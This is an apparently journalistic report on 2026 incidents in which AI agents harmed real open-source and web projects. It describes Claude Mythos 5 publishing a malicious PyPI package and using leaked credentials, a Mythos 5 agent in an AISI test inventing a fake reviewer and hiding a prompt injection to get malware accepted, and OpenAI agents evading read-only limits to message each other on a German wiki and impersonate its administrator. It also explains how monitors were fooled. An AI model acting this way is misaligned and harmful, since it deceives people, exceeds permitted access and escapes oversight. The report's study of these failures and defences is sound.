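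| Signed request | The sender had a particular private key, and nobody changed the signed parts | Which customer gave the instruction, or whether the content is true or safe |
| Identifier tied to an operator | A registrar linked the identifier to a person or organisation | Whether that person approved the action, or whether someone else was using the identifier |

All of these depend on the operator's cooperation. An operator who gives an agent an ordinary account and browser can omit all of them. A site that refused unsigned requests would also refuse almost all of its human visitors.

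### Whether to judge the work or its author

Rathbun complained that matplotlib had judged the author and ignored the code. Some people also object to these restrictions. When GitHub let projects restrict pull requests, a commenter called the feature "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and said it would keep out new members. Visual Studio Magazine reports that others defended it as optional and said developers had requested it for years. In *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), published on the blog of Continue, a company that makes AI coding tools, a contributor of twenty years wrote that the barrier to taking part had only ever fallen until now. GitHub concedes that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most.

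A project that rejects everything found with AI would turn away some valuable reports, as a case at curl shows. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanning tool to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called the report awesome. But Tong is a named person who could answer questions about the report, so the case supports accepting AI-assisted work more than it supports accepting work from agents that nobody answers for.

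The maintainers' main reply is that finding out whether work has merit takes the most time. By the time curl's team knows that nineteen of twenty reports are worthless, it has already spent the 30 hours. Some tasks also exist to benefit the person doing them. The scientific library silx forbids AI on its easy issues because, according to its *Policy on generative AI*, their value "is for a human to learn by doing". Even correct code from an agent defeats that purpose. Shambaugh also told Rathbun that matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI became more reliable.

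Bans may also encourage people to hide their use of AI. In *AI/LLM discussion thread* (erentar2002, 2026), a contributor to a mailing list for mapping software worried that hidden use could be worse than open use, because mistakes in AI-written code have become rarer but harder to find. Curl's experience supports the concern. Stenberg added a form that required people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site covering free software, this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return with a new account the next day. However, the people submitting these reports were hoping for a reward and risked public ridicule if they admitted using AI.

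Projects seem to penalize disclosure of AI use less in ordinary code contributions. *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects* (Sabău, 2026) describes an experiment in which a master's student at Delft University of Technology used GitHub's coding agent to prepare 90 pull requests and submitted them to 45 projects, disclosing the AI in some and not in others. Among comparable projects, disclosure made no meaningful difference to acceptance, though with so few pull requests the experiment could have missed a small penalty. Most of the unsuccessful pull requests received no reply. When maintainers objected to the AI, they were usually concerned about how closely a person had supervised it. Caps and vouching also limit agents whose operators conceal them, but they limit honest newcomers too.

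## The malicious package that Claude released on a public software registry

Programmers download ready-made software components from public package registries, which usually let any account holder release code without anyone reviewing it first. Matplotlib's maintainers, by contrast, could refuse Rathbun's code before anyone installed it. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious package on a registry during a security exercise, after Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

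### How a package registry works

The Python Package Index, or PyPI, is the main registry for Python software. A programmer types the name of a package, and an installer downloads it along with any other packages it needs. Many companies automate this, so a new release can reach their computers without anyone looking at it.

Releasing a package therefore involves both writing code and publishing it. A package can also take effect sooner than text can. Rathbun's blog post could damage Shambaugh's reputation only if people read it, whereas a package can start running as soon as a computer installs it, and can access files and passwords stored there.

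In a supply-chain attack, someone corrupts a component to harm the users of software that depends on it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers used an exposed publishing key to release altered versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. These versions collected credentials during installation and sent them to a remote server. Willison (2026) linked to a transcript in which Claude helped a user confirm that LiteLLM contained malicious code and pointed them to PyPI's security contact.

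### The attack during the exercise

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring it uses on generally available models to measure what the model could do without them.

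In the fictional company's files, the model found a document with instructions for employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to release a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's simulated computers to install it, but it published the package on the real PyPI.

Opening an account took most of the session. The model tried many email providers and looked for a phone number to register with and money to pay for one. According to the timeline Anthropic published in September, the model committed to the plan at around action 70 and released the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen systems then installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked the company's access credentials, which the model used to enter its live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

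### Two reviews and three more incidents

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude had not escaped, because its environment was already connected.

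The first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The review relied on a search by AI agents that missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this second review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

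In one of the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs because its name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application before recognising that the company was real and stopping. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up but found that the command to end the task did not work, and then broke into a third party's system. (A separate case, covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), involved testers who had deliberately allowed internet access.)

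Anthropic's two accounts of the PyPI incident differ on how long the package was available. In July, Anthropic wrote that it was roughly one hour. Its September assessment first gave about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected a day later to less than an hour. The September account also identifies the likely victims more fully. Anthropic now believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware, and this would mean the package reached no ordinary programmers.

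### How the model explained away the evidence

Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that releasing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, citing among its reasons that it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so a correct date can look too late to be real.

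Later evidence did not change this conclusion. When security scanners began to install the package, the model described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from its tools, one at a time and without the model's earlier reasoning. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as pointing to a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

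The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the release, adding evidence that the registry was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the planned release in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of them.

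An honest mistake therefore does not fully explain the attack. If the false belief alone had caused it, evidence that changed what the model wrote about its surroundings should also have changed what it did. The belief still mattered, because the model did not release the package when it was certain the target was real. The model seems to have needed far stronger evidence to stop than to continue. Anthropic also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity and found hints of doubts the model had not written down, but it considers these results inconclusive.

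Recognising that a target is real is not enough to prevent harm. Opus 4.7 wrote that the website it had found was real, but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the attack completely. The model almost never checked whether it had permission.

### Operational failure or faulty model

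In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had given the models false information, and they had arguably been reasonable to believe it. By September, Anthropic had named two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which it defined as interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

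In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as a problem in the supply of test environments rather than four independent model failures. All four took place in environments built by the same partner, and a proper block on internet access would have prevented them. But these shared circumstances don't explain why models behave differently in the same position. When Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and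 Opus 5 every time.

Some of the difference may come from training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one had practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Training may also have made the false belief more likely. Many training tasks take place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests this could bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

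### What the registry could and could not stop

PyPI's defences did not depend on knowing whether the attacker was a person or an AI. Its registration checks delayed the agent for more than a thousand actions. Many people would have given up, but the agent kept looking for a way around the checks. PyPI took the package down within an hour of its release.

Anthropic wrote that PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. A man from Vienna may also have played a part. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) links to the journalist's own story in the newspaper *Der Standard*, and according to that story's web address, he stopped Anthropic's software. Both accounts could be true, because PyPI also relies on outside reports. Approved security partners scan packages and report suspicious ones to PyPI. In a Hacker News discussion of another malicious package, simonw, staticassertion and charcircuit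 debated this system. One of them called it negligent to miss code with such a simple disguise. Another replied that that package had been available for only 46 minutes, less time than scanning usually takes.

Removing a package prevents further installations but cannot recover credentials that it has already sent out. In this case, the security company's scanner ran the package while holding credentials for a live database, which gave the package access to them. The company could have prevented that part of the harm by keeping those credentials away from the scanner, an ordinary application of least privilege.

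Registries and code hosts added other protections during 2026:

- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating components automatically, now waits three days by default before adopting a new release, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026).
- PyPI rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen key cannot tamper with a version people already trust.
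- Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, describes how npm, the equivalent tool for JavaScript, stopped running packages' installation scripts by default.
- PyPI has added a security tab and warnings that help programmers check where a package's files came from, as Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, reports.

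None of these would clearly have stopped Claude's package. It was a new package on PyPI, so the npm change and the rule on old releases did not apply. Knowing where a file came from does not show that it is safe. A three-day delay gives scanners time to find malware before ordinary users install it, but the scanners still have to run the package, and they were the systems affected here. Earlier checks by the registry might help more. Briefly's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* describes Anthropic funding that will partly pay for tools to review every package uploaded to PyPI.

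The clearest security failure was in the test environment. The exercise did not require general internet access, so blocking outgoing connections would have protected outsiders without making the test less useful. Anthropic and Irregular instead relied on a configuration that neither had checked carefully enough, and on a sentence in the prompt that described the environment as isolated but did nothing to isolate it.

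### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

Anthropic also wrote in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. Its evidence comes from its own tests, which ran classifiers over the transcripts of the first three incidents.

The opening instructions triggered the cyber classifiers for three released models, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. That result is weak evidence that the classifiers would catch an agent that turns to the same attack during ordinary programming work. In a more relevant test, Anthropic scored only the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

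Other safeguards did less well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed. The monitor's error is also a reason for some caution about the search of 481 million transcripts, since Claude carried out the second stage.

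Judging by the tests, an ordinary customer probably could not have used a released model for this attack. But some people work without these safeguards, including outside evaluators and the partners who have access to Mythos 5. Security testing needs many of the same actions that the classifiers block.

### Anthropic's changes in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company next paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic then built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

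Anthropic resumed the evaluations with new rules for outside testers. By default, the environment may connect only to the model itself, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to break out, under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge can be solved. An agent that cannot reach its target is more likely to look for another, as three of the four incidents showed.

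Prompts must also state what the exercise covers, and testers should phrase limits as instructions rather than claims. If somebody misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as fake, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies. However, in replays of the PyPI incident, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since.

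Newer models do better, but the problem is not solved. In simulated versions of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results don't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

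Models may be judging more often that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

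## The test agent that invented identities to get malicious code accepted

Claude's package on PyPI needed nobody's approval, but another agent running Mythos 5 needed a maintainer to accept its code and tried to trick one into doing so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent in a security exercise. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, invented a user to vouch for it, and altered its earlier activity when a stranger spotted the malware. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

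### How AISI set up the test

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to break into step by step. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. According to its incident report, AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet.

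AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that these are counts, not rates, because AISI did not show that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one agent, so it is somewhat fairer to compare the share of runs in which each model took such actions. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models never did in the remaining 44 runs.

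A mistake in the instructions made some runs harder. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that AISI gave agents on the newer range a prompt written for the older one. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that, in the two most serious runs, this prompt ruled out the computer through which the agent was supposed to enter. The agent therefore had reason to think it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI does not accept this as a full explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions.

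### The bug fix and the invented reviewer

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words from the fictional scenario and found a software project with a matching name. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in network records on the agent's own machine. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent decided that a computer in the simulated network would automatically install one developer's software, so malicious code in the project would let it in. The Hacker News wrote that the agent's reasoning was "wrong at every link" but that its tradecraft was not.

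The agent researched both developers, opened GitHub accounts under false names and submitted a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. It also sent five file transfers from invented senders, two of them containing malware. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. In a separate GitHub issue, the agent hid a prompt injection for AI coding assistants where a person viewing the page would not see it.

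The project was a network scanner called myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malware, according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026). Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his résumé by helping with projects. When he posted a warning, the agent denied it. A second account, posing as an engineer in Germany named Lena Brandt, then claimed to have reviewed the code and found it safe.

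According to a summary of the agent's reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting as the second user so that the comment would look like "independent feedback". It then used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification". The agent also rewrote the history of its changes, replaced one malicious version with another, and claimed that the harmful code was accidentally left over from private testing.

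Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he had accused someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his conclusion, and repeated the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

Shambaugh described Rathbun's attack as an influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper, and that description fits this agent better. Unlike Rathbun, it hid that it was an AI and posed as several people to get malware into software that others would install.

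Deception occurred in other runs too. In one that Gooding describes, Mythos 5 submitted malicious package files that ran in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's Dependabot. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped from the containers. When GitHub suspended the agent's account, the agent appealed while posing as a human.

### Whether the agent knew the maintainer was real

AISI initially could not tell. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes passages in which the agent weighed whether its surroundings were real, and others in which it called the people it was targeting "personas".

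AISI investigated further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, software periodically summarises an agent's history during long tasks. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation without internet access.

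With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident had shown a similar gap between what the model wrote about its target and what it did.

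The model had some poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude might also keep such a file.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a target the model was allowed to attack and others it was not. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and analysed why it did not in the other cases.

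| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

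These figures may overstate how much safer the newer Claude models are, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated.

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a model held back mainly by obstacles might attack once it gets around them. The obstacles are still useful. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up after failing to get a working email account or pass GitHub's CAPTCHA. In the real run, it failed a CAPTCHA at first but then found a connection on which GitHub did not require one.

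### Why the attack needed both malware and false people

GitHub's access controls worked. The agent could propose a change to myNetwork but could not accept it, so it needed to persuade someone who could.

Security tools can examine the proposed code, but the comments from "Lena Brandt" contained no code. The agent also kept changing the malware, so checking one version did not show whether the next was safe.

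Measures against fake accounts usually target networks that spread a message to a large audience. Here, two accounts in one discussion tried to convince one person, and they looked much like two ordinary users who agreed. GitHub suspended them under its rules on deception and hacking. But if the maintainer had already released the update, suspending the accounts would not have removed the malware from anyone's computer.

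The false reviewer was particularly dangerous because it undermined a correct security warning by making Demir look like one person disagreeing with two. But Demir's warning could be checked, unlike Rathbun's claim that Shambaugh was insecure, because running the code in isolation showed what it did.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A similar but much slower attack had already succeeded against XZ Utils, a widely used free program for compressing data. Strider (2025), an intelligence company, reports that someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the program in November 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) recounts that in February 2024 Jia Tan accepted their own new version, which contained a well-disguised backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran it.

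Popular Linux distributions began to include the backdoor a month later. A Microsoft employee discovered it while investigating how an upgrade had affected the speed of remote logins. In 2025, Strider wrote that nobody had yet identified the person or group behind the name.

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust with real work, while AISI's agent tried to get its code accepted in less than a day and a half. The agent failed, so comparing the two overstates what it achieved. It offered one real bug fix and praise from a person it had invented, which is a weak substitute for two years of contributions.

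Agents could also make the patient method take less effort. An agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and submitted 103 pull requests to 95 projects within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Longform.social reports that projects accepted 23 commits (individual changes) from it. The agent was looking for paid work and told at least one maintainer that it was an AI. Someone planning a supply-chain attack could build a record in the same way without disclosing that an AI was doing the work.

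A human impostor has to write the code, answer questions and keep each false identity consistent. An agent can do this work for many identities at once, and its operator pays mainly for computing. An attacker could then try hundreds of projects, even if most attempts would fail. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches software supply chains, told Reuters that agents could greatly increase the scale of such attacks.

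Speed helps an agent less when maintainers judge contributors by how long they have known them. Kai Gritun's 23 accepted changes were spread over 22 projects, so hardly any maintainer had seen more than one. A maintainer who counts only work on their own project would still have little reason to trust the account. Agents also need someone with authority to accept their code, unless they gain that authority themselves, as Jia Tan did.

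Requiring a second person to approve every change, including a maintainer's own, would have made the XZ attack harder. The fake reviewer at myNetwork shows why that person should be someone the project already knows. Under Ghostty's vouching system, praise from a stranger like "Lena Brandt" would not have counted.

### What stopped the attempt

Demir and the maintainer kept the malware out of myNetwork, but AISI discovered its agent's activity separately. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that this looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, so those restrictions indirectly helped expose it. AISI ended all the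 runs within an hour of the alert.

The smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning had shown signs of detecting the plan. At one point it apparently refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with social engineering, but then resumed the summary, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. AISI had no monitor that could have blocked the agent's actions as they happened.

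AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir, for example, found the pull request by chance and briefly doubted himself. When he tested the code, the agent gained control inside his isolated environment for a short time but got no credentials. If he had tested it directly on his computer, he could have become its first victim.

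Human review is also hard to sustain when there are many contributions. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper write that the software company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, including those from its own staff, and uses language models to help find malicious ones. These models can read far more code than people can, but an attacker can hide instructions for them, as AISI's agent tried to do with coding assistants. A project can use the models to flag suspicious changes and leave the decision to a person.

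Much of the criticism concerned AISI's own precautions. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but not that they attacked real targets, since the classifiers were also off. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." The centre's current technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and now requires testers to justify internet access.

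### Test conditions and the charge of publicity

AISI stressed that it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It tested the models in a configuration the public cannot buy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and objected that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. That is a fair criticism of the decision to leave internet access open, but AISI had asked the agent to attack a simulated network, and nobody had asked it to deceive a real person.

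The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that unnamed commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were meant to show off how powerful the developers' tools were. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* links to an earlier article on whether Anthropic's own disclosure was a "real worry or marketing".

The suspicion makes more sense for a company that sells models than for AISI, which sells none and had to admit its own mistakes. There is also outside evidence that the attack took place. Reuters checked Demir's story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and GitHub confirmed it had suspended the false accounts. Attention to a model's hacking skills may still help its developer. But Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and Mythos 5 had spent much of the run attacking people unconnected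 to its task.

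## The German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages

AISI had let its agent use the internet freely. OpenAI seems to have been stricter with a group of its agents, which could read websites to answer research questions but had no permission to write on them. Between May and July 2026, these agents nevertheless made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site that hardly anyone still used. They exchanged answers there, imitated an administrator and backed up pages while a moderator was deleting them. Researchers outside the company made this public on 4 September.

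DseWiki is a wiki, a website that its readers can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, places it in Graz, Austria, although press reports often call it a German website. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts it and five other wikis that the agents used, but someone else runs DseWiki.

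### How the messages multiplied

In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) takes the main dates from the researchers' report. The first test edits appeared on another wiki's practice page on 11 May. Agents began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and removed the spam on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, an average of more than one a minute.

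On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents began making backups with names that started with ZZZ, which put them at the end of the list. The edits stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

Most of the messages came from agents working on timed research questions, often about obscure American statistics such as cancer rates in Iowa. An agent that found an answer could leave it for others to copy. The agents also shared advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. The questions about cancer rates and wages fit Willison's description of the exercise as a web research test better than the account in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), which describes it as probably a test of hacking ability.

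Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many separate agents ended up on the same forgotten site. Willison suggests training may explain it. Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever leads to success. If a few agents happened to find DseWiki and scored better as a result, training could have made later agents more likely to go there, even if nobody told them about it. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

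Observers disagree about how sinister the messages are. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of them, compared them to "some sort of underground network". Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worries in *Import AI 472* (2026) that such channels could help AI systems develop goals of their own. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were a person. The messages mainly concerned the tasks OpenAI had set, so the agents may have had no other goal. They still show a problem for monitoring, because a developer who checks each agent separately could miss that thousands of them are copying from one another.

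### Why the counts differ

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers' published report gives roughly 18,000.

The Reuters figure is a minimum and counts edits, or saved changes to a page. The larger figures count posts, and one edit can contain several. The researchers also had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so the total depends on how much they recovered and what they counted as a separate post. Some outlets report 18,000 posts on DseWiki alone, while tbreak gives that number as the report's overall total, which may include posts on neighbouring wikis.

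Ars Technica also reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent could sign with several names and several agents could choose the same one. The uncertainty makes little difference to the site, since even 15,000 edits is 750 times as many as it had received in the previous decade.

### What read-only access depends on

OpenAI has not publicly explained how its agents came to post on other people's sites. In a second Reuters story, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman report the researchers' explanation that OpenAI probably let the agents search the web for answers but not post, and that the agents got around this limit.

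Whether an agent is read-only depends partly on the websites it visits, because the operator can control which requests the agent sends, but each site determines what those requests do. Even loading a page can change something, such as a public visit counter. An operator who promises that an agent will only read is therefore relying on the owners of many sites, some built decades ago, who don't know about the promise. Willison called OpenAI's assumption about how sites behave "quite naïve".

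The limit on these agents was stronger than the one in the PyPI exercise, where Anthropic had relied on a sentence in the prompt. Willison infers that OpenAI's agents reached the web through software that blocked most attempts to send data. But even controls outside the model fail when their designers misjudge the systems that the agents connect to.

OpenAI could have let the agents read only sites it had checked, or given them stored copies of web pages. Either would make an agent worse at open-ended research, which often depends on obscure sources, but stored copies would probably work nearly as well for a test with fixed questions. OpenAI could also have monitored the traffic. Thousands of requests to one dormant German wiki should stand out, and if Willison is right about the setup, they all passed through OpenAI's software.

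### The work left to small sites

Leitner told Reuters that the person who runs DseWiki spent hours cleaning up. The backup pages made this harder because deleting a page no longer removed its contents. *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* (Chris, 2026) reports that the site afterwards restricted who could edit it. The restriction protects the wiki from more agents, but it also removes the openness that makes a wiki useful to strangers.

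From 26 May, agents made some of their edits under an administrator's name. In one case, according to the researchers' report as quoted by Techdirt, they registered an account that replaced one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Anyone checking the list of recent changes would have seen a name they trusted. Unlike "Lena Brandt", whom AISI's agent had invented, the administrator was a real person who could have seemed responsible for the edits. The researchers could not work out why the agents used the name.

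A wiki records who changed what, so that readers can see how a page developed and moderators can undo damage. The agents' messages now make up most of DseWiki's record for the past decade. Deleting the pages hides the messages from ordinary readers but leaves them in the edit history.

Similar activity occurred on other small sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Reuters also reports activity on two personal websites belonging to Polish technology workers, some wikis about games and a hobbyist site about text editors. None of their owners answered Reuters, and some may not know that anything happened.

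Larger organisations can investigate for themselves. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits to Wikipedia that never appeared, tried to misuse a citation tool and failed to compromise a note-taking service (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation said such activity can drain sites that already have limited resources. Wikipedia requires approval for bots, but nobody had requested it for these agents.

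OpenAI had not contacted Leitner by 9 September, five days after the story broke. He said it was important not to blame the AI and placed responsibility with "the people and organizations behind it".

### Intrusion, spam or neither

Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the behaviour "falls short of hacking" and is in some ways "closer to spam". DseWiki accepted edits from the public, so an agent did not have to break into it to leave a message. The agents evaded OpenAI's restriction, so a security review of the wiki alone might have found nothing wrong with an individual edit.

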